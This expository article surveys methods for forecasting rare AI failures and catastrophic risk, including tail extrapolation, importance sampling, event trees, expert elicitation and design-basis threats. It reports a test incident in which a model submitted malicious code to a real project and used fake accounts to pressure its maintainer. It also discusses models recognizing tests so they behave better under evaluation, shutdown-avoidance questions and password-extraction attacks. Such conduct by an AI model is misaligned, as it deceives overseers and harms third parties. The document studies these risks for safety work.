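A developer who asked each of 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would cause a failure about once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. It would rise to 3.9% if the second measured value were 1 in 5,000, and fall to 0.6% if that value were 1 in 20,000.

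### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would answer each query with a specific sentence containing a key fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to behave as assistants. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

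Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts, which fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries, were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a lognormal curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. The table converts the average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors.

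| Quantity forecast for the misuse queries | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one query | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted answer across all queries | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

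The first row is consistent with the finding that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten only if the remaining forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these errors involved probabilities so small that the errors hardly mattered, and the average error was less than two percentage points. But a regulator who relied on a single forecast would not know whether it was one of the bad ones, and Jones and colleagues left calculating uncertainty ranges to later work.

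A model could reveal the same fact in many ways, and one particular sentence represents them poorly. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key word. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. They also correctly predicted three-quarters of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set.

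The researchers also studied whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that offered one such action and one acceptable one, using about 100,000 different sets of instructions for its role as an assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the unacceptable action were off by about five percentage points on average, and about a quarter were too low. They caution that a multiple-choice answer might not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

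All these forecasts covered sets at most a thousand times larger than the test set, because researchers had to measure the larger set too in order to check them. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, and note that this extends the line only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. The extrapolations for Yucca Mountain also looked small on such a plot, but they eventually predicted shaking stronger than rock could transmit.

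### Rare answers to ordinary requests

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* why a developer might need to do it. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards, and used another model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

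To estimate such rare probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues deliberately made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal calculations as it ran. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

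The sum covers only the harmful answers among the k samples. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully one time in ten, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each of those harmful answers. The estimate is then 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would give about 50 harmful answers to base the estimate on, while the original would have a 95% chance of giving none.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. It also depends on the judge recognizing harmful answers. The experiments covered small models giving single answers, without the long written reasoning or tool use common in current systems.

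Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but its riskiest rewording had an estimated 19% chance. A test that includes only one wording of each dangerous request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if the tester measures the risk of that wording perfectly.

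Estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. This was easier than predicting real use because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The researchers also divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups.

### Kinds of prompt that the test never included

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

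They divide the forecast error into three main parts. The first is random noise from having so few high scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature, because the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. The third is that real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. This third error may explain why most of the forecasts for machine-written queries were too high while those for real prompts were too low. All the machine-written queries on a given topic came from a single set of instructions, and real users are more varied.

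Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a rare kind that defeats a model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, but ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are unrelated to how it handles the rare kind, no statistical method can forecast the danger using only those scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set standing in for real use, used results on the test set to forecast results on the larger set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

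In one experiment, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but about one in 300 was a much stronger attack. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of including no strong attacks, while the larger set of 891 usually included at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the error itself roughly eight times smaller. Training the model just to leak less often reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without falling into traps, and the squared error fell by a factor of 14.

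Making a model predictable does not necessarily make it safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a rule against adjustments that raised the risk, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. With the rule, both the error and the risk fell. Training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the real toxic prompts by a factor of only about three and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets.

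A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 full replies. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. By the 3/n rule, this result still doesn't rule out a leak rate of one in 2,700 replies.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a frontier model. The method also requires a large set of prompts that resembles real use, which is hardest to get for the rarest attacks.

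### Capability thresholds as tail events

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies extreme value theory to AI without using test data. Perrier imagines a quantity, α, such as the computing power used in training or a measure of how independently a system acts. Below a critical value, α_c, the system is safe and the loss is zero. Above it, the system suddenly changes state and causes harm. The central claim is:

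P(loss > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

Here η(y) is how far past the threshold the system must go to cause a loss greater than y. Perrier assumes that this distance shrinks to zero for very large losses. The chance of an extreme loss would then be almost equal to the chance of crossing the threshold, so regulators could control the first by controlling the second.

Perrier's main example contradicts the assumption. In it, the system's change of state grows with the square root of α − α_c, the distance past the threshold, so larger losses require going further past it. If the loss is the square of that change, it grows in direct proportion to the distance. Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold is 1%, and the chance of going further falls tenfold with each unit of distance. A loss of one unit then has a 0.1% chance and a loss of five units a 1-in-10-million chance, so the 1% figure is little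 help in estimating the chance of the largest losses.

If there were no harm below the threshold, the chance of crossing it would still be an upper limit on the chance of harm. That could justify the practice of acting on capability thresholds without estimating losses. However, Perrier gives no evidence that any AI system has such a threshold and does not specify what α would measure. The companies chose where to set their capability thresholds, and a model just below one may be almost as dangerous as a model just above it.

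### When the test differs from real use

Forecasts from test queries depend on those queries resembling real ones, including the rare ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test and real queries come from the same source and that attackers don't change their approach in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be nearly identical by common statistical measures and still give very different worst cases once the number of inputs is large enough. When they made forecasts for the password game using only the mildest kind of prompt, the squared error rose from about 3 to 14. Training removed most of the error, but it required examples of the stronger prompts.

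A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. Developers have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n × (1 − r) tests provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate becomes:

3 / (n × (1 − r))

If a model completes 300,000 tests without a catastrophe, the ordinary upper limit on its catastrophe rate is 1 in 100,000 tests, at 95% confidence. If the model recognized 99% of them as tests, only the other 3,000 count toward the limit, which rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognized all of them, the tests provide no limit. Testers can't measure the share it recognized just by counting the times it says so, because a model might recognize a test without writing that it has.

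Measuring elicitation probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. If the model is more careful in tests, all its scores will be too low, and the line through the ten highest will forecast only how it behaves in larger tests. Test recognition probably weakens evidence about models acting against their operators more than it weakens evidence about misuse. A tester's request for dangerous information can be word for word the same as a criminal's, while a long simulated task, with an invented company and invented files, gives a model many more clues that it is being tested.

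Measuring the model in real use is a partial remedy. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries after release and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. The model would then have no separate test to recognize. But the evidence would arrive only after the public had been exposed to the model, so a developer would have to start with a small release and expand it as the evidence accumulated.

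Even a perfect forecast of a model's outputs would not give the probability of a catastrophe. The misuse experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one sentence with one key fact, but someone who read it would still need materials, skill and time to hurt anyone. A 1.7% chance of an unwanted answer to the worst of 100,000 queries therefore can't be compared directly with a limit such as one mass-casualty attack in 100,000 years.

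## Estimating an AI catastrophe step by step

Someone who gets dangerous information from an AI model still has to find materials, do the work and avoid the police before hurting anyone. Nobody has seen such a sequence end in catastrophe, but there is some evidence about the separate steps. Nuclear engineers were in a similar position in the early 1970s. No large American power reactor had suffered a meltdown, so they had no accident rate to use, but they had records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. They split the accident into steps, estimated the probability of each and combined the results.

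### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards. It branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If two things must both go wrong to cause the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If either one is enough to cause it, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when both are small.

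Suppose a small pipe in a reactor leaks once in 1,000 years. The leak damages the fuel only if emergency cooling also fails, and radiation escapes only if the containment building then fails too, which it does one time in ten. A fault tree is used to estimate how often the cooling fails. The plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 attempts. Both fail independently once in 10,000 attempts, and the power supply they share fails once in 1,000, so the cooling fails about 1.1 times in 1,000. This puts fuel damage at about once in 900,000 years and a release of radiation at once in 9 million, although nobody has ever seen either. The tree also shows that a third pump would barely help, because the power supply causes about nine-tenths of the cooling failures.

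### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk, recounts in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that one technical adviser wondered at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year.

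Critics objected most to the study's confidence. In 1978, an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also found the summary misleading. The summary, which was the part most people read, had compared the danger from reactors with the danger from meteorites. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

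Another weakness was that safety systems could fail together. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled several safety systems at once. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made this seem almost impossible.

The study's ranking of causes held up better than its estimate of the total risk. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Two months after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. The study had warned about this kind of accident, though one accident can't confirm a probability. Analysts using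 the trees also had to write down their assumptions, so critics could challenge a particular figure instead of the whole conclusion. American regulators now use the method routinely.

### SaferAI's scenario method

SaferAI published a detailed AI version of this approach in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in general, with most of their examples taken from cyberattacks. They calculate risk as:

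expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They begin by choosing scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their lists produce 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set by favouring attacks that have been common, are realistic and are likely to become easier with AI. The final nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state agency stealing secrets.

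They then break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They include a step only if failing at it would end the attack. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, assuming the step before it succeeded.

The researchers next estimate a baseline without AI from past cases and reports by police and security companies, and a security specialist reviews the figures. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.

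The researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to link the estimate to AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest one a model could reliably do, and to estimate how likely a particular criminal group would be to complete a particular step with that model's help. Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers as a group and then answered again. This procedure is less elaborate than the one seismologists use for nuclear sites, but both preserve disagreement among experts.

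Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible yearly damage, which the researchers compare with the baseline. Each run uses only one expert's answers because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them.

An invented example shows how small changes multiply. Suppose 100 groups each attempt 40 attacks a year, each attack must succeed at five steps with a 50% chance at each, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. About 3.1% of attacks succeed, and the expected damage is $62.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the number of groups to 120 and the attempts per group to 50, the expected damage nearly quadruples to about $233 million a year, even though no single factor rises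 by more than 25%.

### Results for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to all nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, in which a mid-level criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates. SaferAI puts the cost of this scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

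For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked it the same kind of question. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

Estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails. It was higher still for a hypothetical model that could do every task in both benchmarks. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell below the baseline at first. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large overall effect. But at least part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts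 gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and narrowing a lopsided distribution lowers its average even if nothing else changes.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their mean for the total damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values must have pulled it up, much as one expert's model had dominated the first Livermore earthquake study. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

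The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. So for some experts, a narrow range was almost no indication that they agreed with the others.

The simulated experts gave step probabilities within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The figures for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore be far too low. These include sabotage of power and water systems, the scenarios most like the catastrophes in the American state laws.

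The results have also dated quickly. The best models in the study solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, which was the state of the art in October 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and think the relative results are more useful, for example in deciding which defences to strengthen. In the ransomware scenario, gaining wider permissions on a machine was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for criminals without AI, but moving between machines was the bigger obstacle for those with the AI of 2025.

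Expected damage is the wrong measure for a catastrophe standard. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from many small thefts or from a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster, and only the disaster would count under California's law. The SaferAI method uses experts' estimates of averages, and its developers acknowledge that it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, which they recommend modelling separately.

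A few other researchers have started with severe harms. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help someone build a self-spreading program like WannaCry or NotPetya, which both caused damage worldwide in 2017. Luca Righetti, also at GovAI, has estimated how much the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI enabled a given additional share of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza.

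### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think assessors can't estimate precise probabilities for events with no history, so they ask for probability bands that each cover roughly an order of magnitude.

To search for dangers, SaferAI picks a few representative attacks and studies them closely. Wisakanto and colleagues instead have the assessor go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor looks for harm both from the system doing something too well and from doing it badly. The assessor then traces paths forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to whatever would make it possible, recording the evidence and assumptions.

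Each path gets a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. A ten-level scale combines the two, and a spreadsheet tool collects the results in a report card. The likelihood comes from a short chain:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose the three estimates are 1 in 4, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Their product is 1 in 4,000, which falls in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 108,000, which covers parts of four tenfold bands. Reporting a band stops people from reading too much into "1 in 4,000", but a single band may still be too narrow.

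Bands could be precise enough for some regulatory purposes. The NRC's proposed class of beyond-design-basis reactor accidents covers a hundredfold range of frequencies, and inspectors only need to know whether an event belongs in that class.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six types of catastrophe, without assigning probabilities. Such a map can still show where a safeguard would interrupt the sequence. Chin also cautions that some disasters don't follow a sequence. Small faults in a tightly connected system can interact and amplify each other, and studying them requires techniques that examine the whole system.

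### How Bayesian networks differ

A tree becomes awkward when one cause affects several branches. A Bayesian network instead represents each uncertain fact as a point, with arrows from causes to effects. Each point has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes.

Suppose a fifth of attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest complete each step 10% of the time. Across all attackers, each step succeeds 26% of the time, and the chance of completing both is 17%. Multiplying 26% by 26% gives only 6.8%, because it ignores the fact that attackers who complete one step are mostly skilled and so are likely to complete the other. A network with "skill" as a shared cause of both steps gives the correct figure. It can also be used to infer skill from results. Once an attacker has completed the first step, the chance that the attacker is skilled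 rises from 20% to 69%.

SaferAI combines its estimates with a simple Bayesian network. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a Bayesian network the centre of their proposal in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They include defenders' measures as well as attackers' abilities, rather than following one attack in detail, and aim to estimate whether the risk has crossed a limit that would require a response, such as pausing a model's release. Such an estimate is closer to what a regulator needs from a reference level.

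Networks become hard to fill in as they grow. A point with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### Near misses in the nuclear industry

A precursor is a real event that went part of the way towards a catastrophe. In precursor analysis, the analyst takes what went wrong as given and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

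The NRC has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which followed the Lewis group's advice to learn more from operating experience. Its staff screen the incident reports that plants must file, find each event's place in the plant's event trees and recalculate the risk. They count an event as a precursor if the resulting chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

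In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. Nothing had escaped, but the NRC calculated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

Dividing the sum of these probabilities by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimated accident rate, even if no accident has occurred. If the precursors in 1,000 reactor-years have probabilities that total 0.05, the estimated rate is 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. The programme's first report, in 1982, used events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a rate of between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. A handful of events, including Three Mile Island, made up most of the total, and the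 industry disputed the result. Even so, the gap was a reason to suspect that the trees might be incomplete.

### The July 2026 test as a precursor

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model had internet access and that its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and describes the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

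People have tried the same thing. In 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins found that XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, contained a hidden way into Linux computers. A contributor had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, urged the maintainer to share control. The malicious code had already reached test versions of several operating systems.

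A precursor analysis of the July test would take the model's submission as given and identify what else would have had to happen for a catastrophe. The probabilities in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Remaining step | Invented probability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer accepts the code | 1 in 10 | Trials with maintainers who agree to take part |
| Nobody finds it before a wide release | 1 in 5 | Past cases, including XZ Utils |
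| Essential services install it | 1 in 100 | Records of which systems use the software |
| An attacker or a model uses it to do more than $1 billion of damage | 1 in 50 | Past attacks through software suppliers |

The product of the figures in the table is 1 in 250,000. If every figure were three times as high, the product would be about 1 in 3,100, so it is weak evidence. The table is still useful for deciding which figures to investigate first. A records search could quickly narrow the uncertainty in the third figure.

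An analyst would also have to decide which conditions to hold fixed, including whether the safeguards are on. The testers had deliberately turned them off. If the safeguards on the public version would have blocked 99 of 100 such attempts, the chance for that version falls to 1 in 25 million. But nobody can assume the 99% figure, since a design-basis standard is partly meant to make developers prove such figures.

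Testers can repeat the event with an AI, an advantage they don't have with reactors. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. An analyst therefore couldn't attribute the whole improvement to safer behaviour, just as failure-free tests are weaker evidence when a model recognizes them as tests.

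### What incident reports would have to record

Most AI incident records could not support this kind of calculation. Jackson and colleagues found that they often note that something happened without describing the tools or abilities the AI system used. Databases of software flaws usually leave out AI's part in an attack even when other sources have confirmed it. Near misses are also poorly documented. To place an event on a tree, an analyst would need at least:

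- the version of the model, its tools and permissions, and the safeguards that were on
- what the model and any people involved did, in order
- which safeguards worked, which failed and which the event never reached
- what finally stopped the event, and whether that was planned or lucky
- any sign that the model thought it was in a test
- how many similar tasks ended without an incident

The last item is easy to overlook, but one attack in 1,000 similar runs would imply a rate 1,000 times as high as one attack in a million runs.

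Companies have little reason to publish such details about their own failures. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report suggested legally protecting those who report in good faith and having a trusted organization outside government and industry collect the reports. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to give information directly to their regulator.

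### Whether the probabilities are usable

Nobody can list every way an AI system might fail. Reactor analysts could at least start from a diagram of the plant, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that a model may find routes to a goal that its designers never considered. Because any list of scenarios is incomplete, workshop participants thought that many current estimates were best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a model fails a standard, but not that it passes, since the unlisted scenarios could push the risk over the limit. If a regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the listed scenarios already add up to 1 in 10,000, the model fails regardless of what the unlisted ones would add.

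The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people understand both AI and computer security, and SaferAI expects to find even fewer who know both AI and biology. Workshop participants considered using skilled general forecasters or experts simulated by AI models instead. They were unsure whether general forecasters could judge technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack. Simulated experts are cheap, but using them means relying on AI models to estimate the risks of AI. A more capable model might also learn to slant its answers.

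Current risk models also leave out some of the ways that steps and quantities affect each other. SaferAI's model estimates each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which partly addresses this. But it treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although more criminals would presumably take up an attack that became profitable. It also assumes that defences stay the same. A reader named Fabien raised both points in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, and suggested it might be more accurate to describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do each year.

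SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leaves each expert imagining a different scenario. They cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the answers, but conceded that these might not apply. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model that connects the questions, which the organizers chose. This seems right. Nuclear power was significantly different because the trees in the Reactor Safety Study drew on measured failure rates, so they brought in information that an expert's overall guess might have missed. When every number in a tree is a judgment, the tree organizes opinions without adding much evidence. SaferAI's researchers would like to compare the two approaches, but haven't yet had the time or money.

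Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasting a risk requires either similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their skill at predicting events that almost never happen. Their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

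Their argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, since companies have records of how often criminals break into networks and what it costs. It is still a good reason not to let a company release a model merely because the company's own estimate is below a limit. But a regulator who uses no estimates must still decide which attacks the safeguards have to withstand, which means judging which ones are likely enough to matter.

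Specialists mostly agree that whether these estimates are good enough depends on how people use them. According to Jackson and colleagues, two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which may be enough to set priorities. Enforcing a risk limit requires cautious upper estimates, which current methods are poor at producing. Workshop participants expected the field to need several competing models, as climate science does, because differences between their results can reveal which assumption matters.

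They have settled little else. They have not agreed how to choose between trees and networks, or how much detail is worthwhile when the data are poor. Most thought that events such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack should trigger an update, but they did not agree on how often to update. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar lack of stable consensus across the field and attributes it to rapid technical change.

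The hardest disagreement is about how to check a model of something that has never happened. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before controlled studies that compare people working with and without AI. It could also compare its forecasts with ordinary crime. If a model predicts ten times as much ransomware damage and security companies see no change, the model is probably wrong. A successful forecast would support the estimates for steps that ransomware shares with sabotage, such as getting into a network. It would help little with the final steps, such as shutting down a city's water supply, which ransomware gangs seldom attempt.

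## Writing a design-basis scenario for AI

Nuclear plants in the United States must be able to fight off an armed attack, although nobody has a reliable figure for how often terrorists will attempt one. Regulators therefore specified the kind of attacker a plant must be able to defeat instead of estimating the probability of an attack. This method suits deliberate misuse of AI, while accidental failures call for a scenario closer to the broken pipe that reactors are designed to withstand.

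### Accidents and attacks

Chin separates deliberate misuse from accidents because different controls work on each. Checking customers' identities and protecting models from theft help prevent misuse. For accidents, Chin recommends making accountability clearer and investigating why systems failed.

A safety standard needs the same division between accidents and attacks, because only attackers react to safeguards. A regulator can therefore describe an accident as a fixed event, but has to describe an attacker as free to change plans.

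A model that evades its operators' control should be classed with attackers, even if no person intended any harm, because, like an attacker, it may look for a way around a safeguard. The regulator could describe it as it would describe a dishonest employee, by specifying its skills, its permissions and the time it has.

### How nuclear regulators specify an attacker

*§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the current American design-basis threat. Nuclear plants must defend against well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to target. The attackers have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and boats. An insider may give them information, disable alarms or join the violence. They can attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

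The public text leaves out the number of attackers. According to POGO (2006), a group that campaigns on government oversight, plants had to prepare for only three before the attacks of September 2001. The NRC raised the number in 2003 and keeps the new one secret.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains how its staff chose the size of the attacking force. They analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare large ones. They also studied the few known attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals. They still had to judge what counted as one attack. One government report described the attacks of September 11, 2001 as four separate but coordinated hijackings, which implies a force of about five, while the FBI treated them as a single act by four teams, which implies a force of 19.

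For its design-basis threat, the NRC considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and limits the threat to what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. It does not call this a worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. The threat therefore excludes attacks from the air, which the NRC considers a job for the military and aviation authorities. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the rule asked for steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. The NRC refused, but it had already ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

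The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on writing such threats. The procedure in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* has five steps:

1. Identify the attackers who could cause unacceptable harm and might want to.
2. Sort them into types and give each type a realistic set of skills, weapons and other traits.
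3. Adjust those traits for policy reasons, such as caution or cost.
4. Adapt them to the particular site.
5. Consult the other authorities and the operators, then settle the final version.

Two of the IAEA's instructions would prevent likely mistakes with AI. Officials must ignore existing defences when they judge what an attacker could do. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not drop an attacker from the list because the developer's current filters would stop that attacker. Officials must also avoid combining the most extreme trait of every known group into one attacker who could never exist.

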